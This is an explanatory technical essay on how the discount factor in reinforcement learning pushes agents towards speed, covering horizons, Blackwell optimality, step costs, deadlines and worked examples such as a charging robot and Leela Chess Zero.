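# The discount factor as an implicit pressure towards speed in reinforcement learning

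## Returns, discount factors and tasks that end at a goal

Reinforcement learning trains a program by reward. The program acts and receives numbers that score the results, and a learning algorithm adjusts it so that the numbers add up to more on later attempts. Suppose a robot has to reach a charger and can take a route of 10 steps or one of 20. It receives a reward of 1 on arrival and nothing before, and then the task ends. The reward is the same however long the robot takes. But the most common way of adding up rewards multiplies each one by the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay, so the shorter route gives a higher total. Designers often choose a discount factor for mathematical convenience, but it also creates a pressure towards speed.

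### States, policies and returns

The robot is the *agent*. A *state* describes the agent's current situation and should include everything that helps predict an action's result. For the robot, this means its position on the floor and perhaps its speed and battery level. An *action* is a choice available to the agent in a state, which for the robot is a move in one of four directions. A *policy* is a rule that gives the action, or the probability of each action, for each state. An *episode* is one run of the task from start to end. After each step, the agent receives a *reward*, a single number that can be zero or negative. The task's designer decides what earns a reward.

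The *return* is the sum of an episode's rewards, each weighted for its delay. Write r₁ for the reward after the first step, r₂ for the reward after the second, and γ (gamma) for the discount factor. The return from the start is then

G = γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + γ³ r₃ + …

In an exercise from *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026), an agent receives rewards of 2, 0 and 5 over three steps, with γ = 0.5. If discounting starts with the first reward, the 2 is multiplied by 0.5 and the 5 by 0.125, so the return is 1 + 0 + 0.625 = 1.625. Many textbooks, including Bista's, give the first reward full weight and start discounting with the second, which makes the return 3.25. The two returns always differ by a factor of γ, so both conventions rank policies the same way.

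A *goal-reaching task* gives its only reward on success and then ends, so the discounted return has a single term. A goal reward R received after T steps is worth γ^T R at the start. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, and success always takes T steps, the expected return is p γ^T R. An *outcome reward* is one given only at the end of an attempt, usually 1 for success and 0 for failure.

The *value* of a state under a policy is the return the agent can expect from that state onwards if it follows the policy. *Dive into Deep Learning* (Zhang, Lipton and colleagues, 2021) uses a standard teaching example in which a simulated robot crosses a frozen lake, a grid of 4 by 4 cells with holes in the ice. The robot receives a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else, and γ is 0.95. Under the best policy, a cell one step from the goal has a value of 0.95, a cell two steps away 0.9025, and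 a cell three steps away about 0.857. The best action in each cell is the one that leads to the neighbour with the highest value. Zhang and colleagues describe the robot's objective as reaching the goal so as to maximise the return. The rewards include no penalty for time, but discounting reduces the value by 5 per cent with each step of distance from the goal.

### Why designers discount

Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, sort the usual reasons for discounting by where the discount factor comes from. Sometimes it is part of the task, because rewards lose value with delay and γ measures how fast. Otherwise it is part of the solution method, and they call it artificial.

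The most familiar reason of the first sort is a preference for earlier reward. Economists discount future money because of interest and inflation, and γ corresponds to an interest rate of (1−γ)/γ per step, or about 5.3 per cent for γ = 0.95. If the rewards are payments and the steps are years, discounting this way may be exactly right.

Discounting can also represent an uncertain end. Suppose that on every step something outside the robot's control, such as an engine failure or a person with an off switch, stops it with probability 1−γ. The chance that it is still running after T steps is γ^T, so its expected reward without discounting is γ^T R, the same as before. Dewanto and Gallagher caution that a constant γ fits only if the danger is the same in every state and after every action. It would not fit a robot whose short route runs along the top of a staircase and whose long route avoids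 the staircase, because the danger depends on the route.

A looser version of this argument is common in teaching. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) justifies discounting on the ground that outcomes become less certain the longer they are delayed. This fairly describes many tasks, but not every task that has a discount factor. In Zhang and colleagues' frozen lake task, each move works as intended and the robot faces no risk of random shutdown, so the discount factor of 0.95 must be there for another reason.

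One such reason is that discounting keeps the total reward finite. Without it, an agent that receives 1 on every step forever collects an infinite total, and so does an agent that receives 2, so their totals can't be used to rank them. With γ = 0.9 the totals are 9 and 18. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) introduces discounting to get around what it calls a technical problem, by letting the agent "prioritize the present over the future". The formal requirement is only that the weights on all future rewards add up to a finite number, but meeting it gives the agent a time preference.

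Convergence is a second. *Value iteration*, the algorithm that Zhang and colleagues run on the frozen lake, starts from arbitrary guesses and recomputes each state's value from the values of the states that can follow it, over and over. Take any two sets of guesses and apply one round to both. The largest gap between them shrinks at least by the factor γ:

largest gap after a round ≤ γ × largest gap before it

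Repeated rounds therefore move all starting guesses towards the same answer. With γ = 0.9 the gap is certain to be below a tenth of its original size after 22 rounds, and with γ = 0.99 after 230. With γ = 1 the inequality no longer guarantees that the gap shrinks, although the algorithm may still converge on particular tasks. Dewanto and Gallagher list a related benefit of a lower γ for algorithms that learn from samples. It gives less weight to distant, noisy rewards, so the estimates vary less from sample to sample, but it also introduces a systematic error.

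Whatever the reason, the formula is the same. A designer who sets γ = 0.99 to make an algorithm converge gets an agent that acts as though it faced a 1 per cent chance of shutdown on every step, or as though the charger lost 1 per cent of its worth on every step. It makes no difference to the agent's behaviour that the designer believes neither. (The exchange also runs the other way. An engineer who knows the true failure rate and sets γ to match it gets the convergence guarantee for free.)

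Some evidence suggests that discounting in research is usually artificial. Dewanto and Gallagher point out that researchers typically train an agent on discounted rewards, then report its undiscounted total reward over test episodes with a fixed maximum length. If γ represented a real chance of sudden termination, researchers would draw test episode lengths at random to match. They do not, so the published score measures a different quantity from the one the agent learned to maximise.

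The difference can change what the agent learns to do. Dewanto and Gallagher trained agents on a small grid-navigation task with a range of discount factors, using Q-learning, a standard algorithm that learns values from experience. With γ below about 0.83, the agents learned policies that earned less reward per step than the best one. With higher factors they learned the best policy, but took longer as γ approached 1. The threshold varied from task to task, and Dewanto and Gallagher stress that it is hard to work out even with complete knowledge of the task's rules.

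### How tasks end

The finite-sum argument for discounting has little force in a goal-reaching task. The robot's undiscounted total is 1 if it reaches the charger and 0 if it never does, so it is finite either way. But the undiscounted total can't distinguish between the two routes, since both give 1. Dewanto and Gallagher count this as a defect of undiscounted totals. They give an example of a task with an end in which two policies each collect a total of 2, but only one of them is optimal under every discount factor below 1. In their view, discounting is useful here because it separates policies that the total leaves tied. Whether this is welcome depends on the designer, because discounting favours reaching the charger in 10 steps over 20 even if the designer is indifferent between them.

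Other tasks, such as controlling a chemical plant, never end. For these, the sum of rewards must be kept finite by discounting or replaced by the average reward per step. A task with a goal can also be part of an endless one. Dewanto and Gallagher describe a model in which the agent returns to the start after each success and tries again. If the robot does this, the 10-step route brings in nearly twice as many rewards as the 20-step route over any long stretch of time. Hurrying is then justified even without a discount factor, because time spent on one trip delays the next, but this reason doesn't apply to a robot that charges once and stops.

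A third group of tasks stops at a fixed time. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026), a doctoral thesis, notes that a fixed horizon keeps the total finite, which removes the need for γ, and also avoids "discounting bias", the systematic tilt towards short-term rewards that exponential weights produce. A fixed horizon still creates time pressure, because it sets a deadline. If the robot has 30 steps, both routes earn a return of 1, and the shorter route gains nothing by finishing earlier. If it has only 15, the long route earns nothing. The best policy may also have to depend on the time remaining. Dewanto and Gallagher give the example of a basketball shot from beyond half court, which makes sense only in the last seconds of a game.

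Engineers often cut training episodes short only to give the agent fresh starts, even when the task has no time limit. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) distinguishes these cut-offs from time limits that are part of the task, and describes the common mistake of treating a training cut-off as a real ending. Many algorithms use their current estimate of the value of the state the agent has reached in place of the rewards they have not yet seen, a technique called *bootstrapping*. This value should be zero at a real ending but not at a cut-off, where the agent could still have earned rewards. Suppose training stops the robot 15 steps along the 20-step route. It is five steps from the charger, so its position is worth γ⁵ R. An algorithm that uses zero instead teaches the robot that the long route fails. The paper's remedy is to keep using the estimated value at the cut-off. Without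 it, the cut-off acts as a deadline that the engineer did not intend, just as a γ chosen for convergence makes the agent prefer short routes.

### Charging for time openly

A designer who wants speed can also build it into the reward, usually with a *step cost*, a fixed penalty c for every step. With no discounting, a robot that reaches its goal after T steps has a return of R − cT. With c = 0.01, the short route to the charger has a return of 0.90 and the long one 0.80. A common choice for a robot in a maze is a reward of −1 per step until it escapes and no reward for escaping, so the return is minus the number of steps.

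Suppose the maze robot gets a reward of 1 for escaping, with no step cost and γ set to 1, and each episode runs until it gets out. Even aimless wandering eventually finds the exit of a small maze, so the robot already earns the maximum return. Further training cannot improve that return, and the robot's escapes need never get faster. Adding a step cost fixes this, as does setting γ to 0.99. A designer who sets γ to 0.99 out of habit may never find out that the reward itself did not favor faster escapes.

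Many tasks have both a step penalty and a discount factor. Bista gives the example of a grid world in which a robot looks for a charging station, with rewards of +10 for reaching the charger, −5 for hitting a wall and −1 for an ordinary step. Bista explains that the step penalty encourages shorter paths, and that γ determines the balance between reaching the goal fast and valuing longer-term reward. The robot therefore has two incentives to hurry. The designer can read the size of the first directly from the reward function, which subtracts 1 for each extra step. The size of the second isn't written there, because it depends on γ as well as the distance to the goal and the reward for reaching it.

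When a goal-reaching task rewards only the outcome and has no step cost, the only pressure towards speed comes from the discount factor. How strong is that pressure, and is it the kind the designer would have chosen?

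## Why discounting makes an agent hurry, and when it does not

The expected return p γ^T R of a goal-reaching task assumes that every success takes the same number of steps, T. Usually the number varies from attempt to attempt, because the agent or its surroundings behave partly at random, so γ^T has to be averaged:

expected return = R × p × (average of γ^T over the attempts that succeed)

R is the same for every policy, so it does not affect which policy is best. A reward of 100 for reaching the charger creates the same preference between routes as a reward of 1. The agent can raise its expected return only by succeeding more often, which raises p, or by succeeding sooner, which raises the average of γ^T.

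With R = 1 and γ = 0.99, the 10-step route to the charger is worth 0.99^10 = 0.904 and the 20-step route is worth 0.99^20 = 0.818, so the robot loses nearly a tenth of the value by taking the longer route. However, time affects the return only when an attempt succeeds. An attempt that fails after 5 steps and one that fails after 500 both return 0, so discounting creates no pressure to abandon a hopeless attempt early.

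The same pressure acts on each step. Let V be the value of the robot's current state, and suppose the robot stands still for one step and then carries on as planned. Every future reward then arrives one step later, so the value falls from V to γV, a loss of (1−γ)V. One step from the charger, V is 0.99, and a pause reduces the value by about 0.01. The pause has no effect if γ is 1, and the robot gains by pausing if V is negative and γ is less than 1.

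### No discount, no hurry

Without discounting or a step cost, a tie like the one between the two routes recurs at every step. A robot next to the charger can move onto it now or wait one step and then move, and both plans are worth 1. If it waits, it faces the same choice with the same values. A learning algorithm that breaks ties arbitrarily may produce a robot that always waits and never charges, even though no single pause reduces the reward it can still collect. With γ = 0.99, moving now is worth 0.99 and waiting one step is worth about 0.98, so the tie disappears.

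*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, gives the natural rewards for a chess program as +1 for winning, −1 for losing, and 0 for a draw or any position before the end. Without discounting, a win in 30 moves and a win in 130 both give a return of +1.

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source chess program that learns from games against itself. According to a match report on its blog, most people see it as a program that wears its opponents down and passes over the quickest mate. *Lc0 v0.25 has been released* (Leela Chess Zero, May 2020) announced a "moves left head", an extra output of the neural network that forecasts how much longer the game will last. The developers hoped to use the forecast to steer the program's search towards shorter wins and reduce "shuffling", or moving pieces about to no purpose. They also hoped to use it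 when generating training games, so that later networks would learn to play more directly even without the forecast.

The outcome alone gave the program little reason to learn to win faster. Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, tested Leela Chess Zero on endgames with three or four pieces, for which complete databases of perfect play exist. They counted a move as a mistake only if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss. With its strong network and 400 search simulations per move, the program made no mistakes in the three-piece endgames and 714 in about 20.6 million four-piece positions. A program can meet this standard almost perfectly and still win slowly. Haque and colleagues left the study of moves that keep the win but delay mate to future work. They also asked how often such moves would run into the 50-move rule, which lets a player claim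 a draw after 50 moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. Under this rule, too much delay can turn a won position into a draw.

There is little evidence on whether the remedy worked. Richardson, in the forum thread *Lc0 Game Length*, writes that the moves left head tends to reduce pointless play in endgames but does not appear to make the program stronger. This is one user's impression, but it fits the rewards, because a fast win scores no more than a slow one. The case also does not prove that the missing discount caused the shuffling, since errors in the network's evaluation of positions could produce aimless moves too. A contributor to another thread, *Leela and the curse of not finishing a won match cleanly*, suggests changing the behaviour with a scoring system that gives 1 point for a win in 100 moves, 1.1 for a win in 90 and 1.2 for a win in 80.

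A discount factor amounts to such a scoring system, but if the bonus for speed is too large, the program may choose a risky short cut over a certain win. A forecast of game length need not create this danger. The designer wants a discount factor close enough to 1 that speed matters only when choosing between equally reliable policies.

### Success first, then length

The mathematician David Blackwell studied this limit in 1962. A policy is *Blackwell optimal* if there is some threshold below 1 such that the policy is optimal for every discount factor γ between that threshold and 1. The 10-step route to the charger beats the 20-step route at every γ between 0 and 1, so it is Blackwell optimal, even though the two routes tie at γ = 1.

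*Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) restates the classical result for tasks with finitely many states and actions. A Blackwell optimal policy always exists, and the discount factors from 0 up to 1 divide into a finite number of segments, each with its own optimal policy. In a task with a maximum length, this is because the value of each policy is a polynomial in γ, and two different polynomials can cross only a finite number of times. Since there are finitely many policies, there must be a last crossing below 1, and their ranking stays the same for all γ between that crossing and 1.

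What does a Blackwell optimal policy do when the only reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure? Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, answer this for tasks with a maximum length of H steps. They give the first reward full weight, so a success at step T is worth γ^(T−1). When γ is close to 1, each step after the first takes off roughly 1−γ, which gives

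γ^(T−1) ≈ 1 − (1−γ)(T−1)

Averaging over successful attempts and multiplying by the chance of success gives the value of a whole policy:

value ≈ p (1 − (1−γ)(L−1))

Here L is the mean length of the policy's successful attempts. (If discounting starts with the first reward, L−1 becomes L.)

As γ approaches 1, the length term shrinks towards zero because it carries the factor 1−γ, while any difference in p between two policies stays the same size. Once γ is close enough to 1, the more reliable policy is therefore better, however slow it is. If the two policies are equally reliable, p cancels and the one with the smaller L is better. Ayoub and colleagues conclude that every Blackwell optimal policy maximises the probability of success and, among the policies that do so, has the shortest mean length. They describe this as solving a *stochastic shortest path problem*, where the aim is to reach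 a goal at the lowest expected total cost when actions have uncertain results. Here the cost is the number of steps, and success takes priority over reducing it.

The approximation may need a discount factor closer to 1 when the task is longer. Ayoub and colleagues show that its error is at most (H−1)(H−2)(1−γ)²/2. For a task of up to 4 steps (H = 4) and γ = 0.95, this bound is 0.0075. For a task of up to 2,000 steps and γ = 0.999, the bound is about 2, which is useless because the quantity being approximated lies between 0 and 1. Raising γ to 0.99999 reduces the bound to 0.0002.

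The approximation also omits a slight preference for variable completion times. A policy that always succeeds at step 3 and one that succeeds at step 2 or step 4 with equal probability have the same p and L. At γ = 0.95, the first is worth 0.9025 and the second 0.9037, because finishing a step early gains slightly more than finishing a step late loses. If γ is close enough to 1, such differences affect which policy is better only when p and L are both tied.

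Ayoub and colleagues illustrate the danger of a lower γ with a small task and three policies. The first policy succeeds in 2 steps with probability p and otherwise fails. The other two always succeed in 3 or 4 steps, taking the fourth step with probabilities q₁ and q₂ respectively. With p = 0.9, q₁ = 0.2 and q₂ = 0.6, the values are as follows.

| Policy | Chance of success | Mean steps to success | Value at γ = 0.9 | Value at γ = 0.95 | Value at γ = 1 |
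|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 0.9 | 2 | 0.810 | 0.855 | 0.900 |
| Reliable (q₁ = 0.2) | 1 | 3.2 | 0.794 | 0.893 | 1 |
| Reliable, slower (q₂ = 0.6) | 1 | 3.6 | 0.761 | 0.875 | 1 |

At γ = 0.9, the agent chooses the quick policy, accepting one failure in ten to save about one step. At γ = 0.95, it chooses the reliable policy with q₁ = 0.2. The switch occurs at γ ≈ 0.915, where 0.9γ = 0.8γ² + 0.2γ³. At γ = 1, the reliable policy with q₁ = 0.2 ties with its slower counterpart. A designer would probably therefore prefer γ = 0.95 to these other values, because it favours the faster reliable policy over the slower one without making the agent choose the quick policy.

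That threshold depends on the task and the available policies. If the quick policy succeeded 99 times in 100, its speed would outweigh its small loss of reliability up to γ ≈ 0.992. Even with the task unchanged, the threshold would be about 0.936 if the agent could choose only between the quick policy and the slower reliable one, because reliability would then take more time. If the quick policy were unavailable, the agent would choose correctly at every γ between 0 and 1.

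The quick policy fails only because it sometimes picks a bad action at random. An agent that always picked the good action would succeed in 2 steps every time and beat all three policies at any γ above 0. Ayoub and colleagues deliberately leave this policy out, as a simple model of neural networks that sample their actions and give each one some probability. The threshold therefore depends on what the agent can learn as well as on the task.

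Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023), in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, named the threshold the *Blackwell discount factor* and showed that it exists in every task with finitely many states and actions. Any policy that is optimal at a higher γ is Blackwell optimal. If designers knew the threshold, they could pick one discount factor above it and solve a single discounted problem. Usually they don't know it, and researchers are still working on bounds. *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (2026) extends the argument to games between two players. Once one player's policy is fixed, the other player faces an ordinary one-player task. The paper proves that an interest rate low enough for all the tasks of this kind is also low enough for the game. (A low interest rate corresponds to a discount factor close to 1.)

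An agent that has to handle many tasks needs a discount factor above all their thresholds. Ayoub and colleagues point out that a finite collection of tasks always has such a γ, because the highest threshold is still below 1. But one task with a high threshold can weaken the time pressure in all the others. If its threshold is 0.992, an extra step can reduce the value by at most 0.8 per cent, even in tasks where a discount of 8 per cent per step would have been safe.

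The existence proof requires a finite set of policies, and its conclusion can fail without one. Suppose a robot can choose any speed setting from 0 to 1. At setting x it saves x steps on average and fails with probability x². A small increase from 0 saves time and adds very little risk of failure, so with γ close to 1 the best setting is about (1−γ)/2. This is above 0 for every γ below 1. No single setting is optimal for all discount factors near 1, so this robot has no Blackwell optimal policy, and any discounting at all makes it give up some reliability. The loss can be tiny. At γ = 0.99, the best setting is about 0.005 and the robot fails about once in 40,000 attempts.

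Neural networks that choose actions at random also have a continuous range of policies. Ayoub and colleagues avoid this problem by analysing the policies that result when each network always takes its most probable action. There are only finitely many such policies. Their theorem describes the best of them but doesn't guarantee that training will find it, so experiments are needed to test whether discounting shortens a real model's answers without reducing accuracy. Ayoub and colleagues also ran such experiments.

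### When the agent has reason to wait

Discounting makes an agent hurry only if the agent expects a positive return. A one-step pause with no reward changes the value of the current state from V to γV, which is a loss if V is positive. If V is negative, γV is closer to zero, so the agent is better off waiting.

A penalty of 1 at step T lowers the return by γ^T. With γ = 0.99, the reduction is 0.904 at step 10, 0.366 at step 100 and 0.007 at step 500. An agent that can't avoid the penalty therefore does best to postpone it as long as possible.

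Designers sometimes use this deliberately. In the pole-balancing task in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, an agent pushes a cart along a track to keep a hinged pole upright. One version of the task uses discounting and gives a reward of −1 when the pole falls and 0 at all other times. The return is then related to −γ^K, where K is the number of steps before the failure, and the agent maximises it by keeping the pole up. If each attempt ended at the first fall and γ were 1, a fall after 5 steps and a fall after 5,000 would both give a return of −1, so only discounting gives the agent a reason to delay the fall.

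In chess, with discounted rewards of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the winning side would look for the fastest mate and the losing side for the longest defence. The databases that Haque and colleagues used measure distance to mate on this assumption.

The same asymmetry can appear in a task with one agent if the designer scores failure as −1 instead of 0. Suppose the agent succeeds with probability p, and success and failure both come after T steps. The expected return is then pγ^T − (1−p)γ^T, or (2p−1)γ^T, so the agent gains by finishing early if its chance of success is better than even and by stalling if it is worse. With 0 for failure, the expected return is pγ^T, and the agent gains by stalling only if the extra time improves its chances. A designer may choose −1 only to discourage wrong answers, but this score also rewards the agent for delaying the end of an attempt that is going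 badly.

Discounting can also make V negative when the undiscounted total is positive. Suppose a robot receives a reward of −1 on its first step through a gate and 1.05 on its tenth. Without discounting, the total is 0.05. With γ = 0.99, the two rewards are discounted to −0.990 and 0.950, so the total is −0.040. If staying outside gives a reward of 0, the robot will stay there forever, as it would with any lower positive γ.

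Rewards for individual steps can have a similar effect. Designers often add them to encourage good behaviour along the way, such as keeping to a path. Suppose the robot receives a bonus b on every step, including the last, as well as R for reaching the charger. Its return is

bγ + bγ² + … + bγ^T + γ^T R = bγ/(1−γ) + γ^T (R − bγ/(1−γ))

The term bγ/(1−γ) is what the robot would collect by never finishing. Only the second part depends on T, the time the robot takes to finish. The robot therefore hurries if R is larger than bγ/(1−γ) and prolongs the episode if R is smaller.

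With γ = 0.99, the factor γ/(1−γ) is 99. For R = 1 and a bonus of 0.005, the bracket is 0.505, so the robot still hurries, but with about half the original incentive. With a bonus of 0.02, the bracket is −0.98, and the robot's best policy is to wander near the charger without ever docking. Raising γ to 0.999 increases the factor to 999, and then even a bonus of 0.005 is enough to keep the robot from docking. A designer who raises γ to make the agent more careful could therefore stop it from finishing the task.

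Some real tasks reward each step but not arrival. *What Matters in Reinforcement Learning for Tractography* (Théberge, Descoteaux and colleagues, 2023) studies agents that trace nerve fibres through brain scans. At each step the agent extends a line and is rewarded according to how well the new segment lines up with the local fibre direction and with the previous segment. A well-aligned step earns a positive reward, so a longer line earns more than a shorter one of equal quality, with or without discounting. The episode ends if the line leaves the permitted region, bends too sharply or grows too long. The task needs these stopping rules, where other tasks could use a goal reward, because an agent that can continue with good alignment has no incentive to stop.

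A bonus on every step adds a constant to every reward. In an endless task, this does not change the best policy, and proving so is an exercise in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*. Adding a constant k to every reward adds kγ/(1−γ) to the value of every state under every policy (k/(1−γ) in the textbook's convention), so the differences in value between policies stay the same. Only the differences between rewards matter, and a designer could make every reward positive or every reward negative without changing what the agent should do.

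The same is not true of a task that ends, such as the maze running in the next exercise, because the agent stops receiving the constant when the episode ends. Adding k = 1 to every reward in the charging task, with γ = 0.99, raises the return of the 10-step route from 0.904 to 10.37 and that of the 20-step route from 0.818 to 18.85. The longer route now has the higher return because it collects the extra reward on more steps. Subtracting a constant has the opposite effect because it adds a penalty to every step.

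The textbook treats the two kinds of task together by representing the end of an episode as a final state that the agent can never leave and that pays 0 on every step. If the designer also added k to those zeros, both routes would gain the same amount and the robot would still take the short one. In practice the episode stops, so the rewards after the end stay at 0 while all the others change. Zero therefore has a meaning in a task that ends, because it is what the agent receives for being finished. In a maze that pays −1 per step, finishing is better than continuing. If the designer adds 1 to each of those rewards, every step pays 0 and the robot has no reason to leave the maze.

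## How the discount factor sets a time horizon

A small change in the discount factor γ can greatly change how much an agent values distant rewards. A reward 500 steps away keeps 0.7 per cent of its value at γ = 0.99 and 61 per cent at γ = 0.999. Converting γ into a number of steps makes such differences easier to see.

### Effective horizon and half-life

The *effective horizon* is 1/(1−γ), the rough number of steps over which future rewards still carry weight. To derive it, suppose the robot receives a reward of 1 on every step forever, and give the first reward full weight. Call the total S:

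S = 1 + γ + γ² + γ³ + …

Multiplying S by γ gives the same series without its first term, so γS = S − 1 and S = 1/(1−γ). At γ = 0.99, the endless stream is worth the same as 100 undiscounted rewards.

The *half-life* is the number of steps of delay that halves a reward's present value. Setting γⁿ = 0.5 and taking logarithms gives n = ln 0.5 / ln γ. When γ is close to 1, ln γ is close to −(1−γ), so the half-life is about 69 per cent of the effective horizon.

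| γ | Effective horizon (steps) | Half-life (steps) | Value of a reward of 1 after 100 steps | Steps until 1 per cent of the value is left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 7 | 0.00003 | 44 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 14 | 0.006 | 90 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 69 | 0.366 | 458 |
| 0.995 | 200 | 138 | 0.606 | 919 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 693 | 0.905 | 4,603 |

Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.95 adds 10 steps to the effective horizon, while the much smaller increase from 0.99 to 0.999 adds 900. *Gamma-Nets* (2019) presents a neural network that estimates values for whatever discount factor it receives as input. Because long horizons are close together when expressed as γ, and short ones are close together when expressed in steps, the paper suggests giving the network both γ and the horizon.

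The weight on future rewards shrinks gradually, with no cutoff at the horizon. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.366 after 100 steps and 0.362 after 101. Over an infinite number of steps, 37 per cent of the total weight lies beyond the first 100. A reward of 1 at a charger 300 steps away is worth 0.049, and if the charger is the only source of reward, the best policy is still to take the shortest route to it.

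Each step of delay reduces the value of reaching a goal by a fraction 1−γ, which is 1 divided by the effective horizon. With a horizon of 100 steps, that fraction is 1%, however far away the goal is. But the absolute loss shrinks with distance. At γ = 0.99, with a reward of 1 at the goal, one more step reduces the value by about 0.009 on a 10-step route and 0.00007 on a 500-step route. Errors in a learned value estimate can easily hide a difference that small.

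### A world that may end at any step

Discounting a single goal reward has the same effect as a constant chance of shutdown, and the same is true of any sequence of rewards. Suppose that on each step, before the reward arrives, the world ends with probability 1−γ, whatever the agent does. The agent receives the reward r_t only if the world survives t steps in a row, which has probability γ^t. On average, then, r_t contributes γ^t r_t to the total. Adding up the contributions gives

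expected undiscounted total = γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + γ³ r₃ + … = G

If the rewards are random, their averages replace them, provided that the time at which the task ends is independent of the rewards. Every policy has the same value in both versions of the task, so the best policy is also the same.

If the world continues after each step with probability γ, it is certain to reach the first step, reaches the second with probability γ, the third with probability γ², and so on. The average number of steps is therefore 1 + γ + γ² + …, which equals 1/(1−γ). This means the effective horizon is the world's average lifespan, and the half-life is the number of steps after which it has a 50% chance of having ended.

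If the world ends with probability 1 − γ at each step, the expected time remaining does not depend on how long the world has already lasted. At γ = 0.99, the average time remaining is 100 steps at the start, and it is still 100 steps if the world survives to step 500. The horizon stays the same distance ahead, so a discounted agent does not need to track elapsed time. In the same state, it has the same reason to hurry at step 500 as at step 1.

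The equivalence is useful when the simulation leaves out a danger. But suppose the simulated robot already breaks down with probability 0.01 on every step, and a breakdown ends the episode without reward. The robot's chance of reaching the charger after T steps then includes the factor 0.99^T. If the designer also sets γ to 0.99 to allow for breakdowns, they are counted twice. The robot acts as though breakdowns were about twice as common, and its horizon shrinks from 100 steps to about 50.

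Counting the risk of breakdown twice can change which route the robot takes. Suppose the 10-step route to the charger crosses a gap where the robot has a 15% chance of falling, while the 20-step route has no gap. If breakdowns are counted once, the robot's chance of arriving is 0.85 × 0.99^10 = 0.769 by the short route and 0.99^20 = 0.818 by the long one. Discounting these chances by 0.99 per step, as a precaution against breakdowns, gives values of 0.695 and 0.669. The robot then takes the short route, although it is less likely to reach the charger that way.

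The error is different when the danger depends on the action. In a test task from *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, a car is in a queue, nine places from its exit. Staying in the queue moves the car forward one place with probability 0.5. Overtaking moves it forward with probability 0.8, but causes a crash with probability 0.1, which ends the episode. The only reward is 1, for reaching the exit.

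With no time limit and no discount, a driver who stays in the queue always reaches the exit eventually. One who always overtakes gets past each place with probability 8/9, so reaches the exit about 35 times in 100. If a designer sets γ to 0.9 to represent the crash risk, the discount counts a risk that the return already includes, and it also applies to staying in the queue, where there is no risk. The value of staying falls from 1 to 0.16, and the value of always overtaking falls from 0.35 to 0.12. Staying is still better, but by much less, and if γ is below about 0.857, always overtaking becomes the best policy.

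### Deadlines

A fixed deadline, like the charging robot's limit of 30 or 15 steps, creates no pressure until time runs short. In the queue example, suppose the car is one place from the exit and there is no discounting. If one step is left, overtaking succeeds with probability 0.8 and staying with probability 0.5, so the driver should overtake. If two steps are left, caution is better. The driver can stay first and overtake only if the queue does not move, which succeeds with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.90, while overtaking first, and again if necessary, succeeds with probability 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.88.

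With a discount and no deadline, the best action in this task is the same at every place in the queue and at every moment. A driver with γ = 0.8 should overtake from the start, and one with γ = 0.99 should never overtake.

A deadline can be a reason to wait. In the Last Moment problem from *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, an agent can stay where it is for no reward, or jump for a reward of 1 and then receive −1 on every remaining step. If the episode has a fixed length and no discounting, the best plan is to stay until the last step and then jump. Without the deadline, a discounted agent that jumps receives γ − γ² − γ³ − …, which is positive only if γ is below 0.5. No discount factor makes it best to wait and then jump, because the agent should jump immediately if γ is below 0.5 and never jump if γ is above 0.5.

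An agent that faces a deadline needs to know how much time is left. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* compared agents that received the remaining time as an input with agents that did not. In the queue task, the agents that knew the time learned to switch from safe to dangerous actions at the right moments, while the others settled on various worse mixtures that depended on the random seed. In another task, a simulated one-legged robot had 300 steps to travel as far as it could. When it knew the remaining time, it learned to throw itself forward just before the deadline, because falling no longer had a downside. The paper notes that this policy would be useless if the aim were to keep moving.

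A time limit also affects how easily an agent learns. *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning* (2024) studied tasks where the agent must reach a target as quickly as possible. The experimenters varied the time limit and counted how often an untrained policy hit the target within 20,000 steps. This count correlated with final performance, and the paper recommends tuning the limit instead of treating it as a fixed part of the task. A designer who shortens the limit to encourage speed may also change how often the agent finds the goal during training.

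A single fixed behaviour may not be enough if the deadline varies from one run to the next. *Time Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (Reinke, 2020) introduced two algorithms that let an agent adapt to a new time limit without further training.

### The length of a step

The horizons in the table are in steps, so their length in seconds depends on how long a step lasts. If a robot chooses an action every tenth of a second with γ = 0.99, the weight on future rewards halves every 6.9 seconds. If an engineer makes the controller ten times faster without changing γ or the reward, this half-life falls to 0.69 seconds, and a reward several seconds away counts for much less.

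Defining the discount factor per second keeps the preference the same when the step length changes. If this factor is g, a reward after s seconds is multiplied by g^s, and the discount factor for a step of δ seconds is γ = g^δ. *Time Discretization-Invariant Safe Action Repetition for Policy Gradient Methods* (2021) uses this rule. Making the step k times as long changes the discount factor per step to g^(kδ) = γ^k. The faster controller has k = 0.1, so its discount factor must be 0.99^0.1, or about 0.999.

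*Making Deep Q-learning methods robust to time discretization* (2019) adjusts rewards and learning rates, as well as γ, for the length of a step. Its comparison runs omitted the adjustments to rewards and learning rates but kept the one to γ, "to prevent unfair shortsightedness". Farrahi (2023), in *Reducing the Cost of Cycle-Time Tuning for Real-World Policy Optimization*, tested two standard algorithms on simulated and real robots with a range of step lengths. Rules that set the algorithms' parameters from the step length did at least as well as the usual fixed values, and significantly better for most step lengths. Because the rules covered several parameters, the improvement can't be credited to any one of them.

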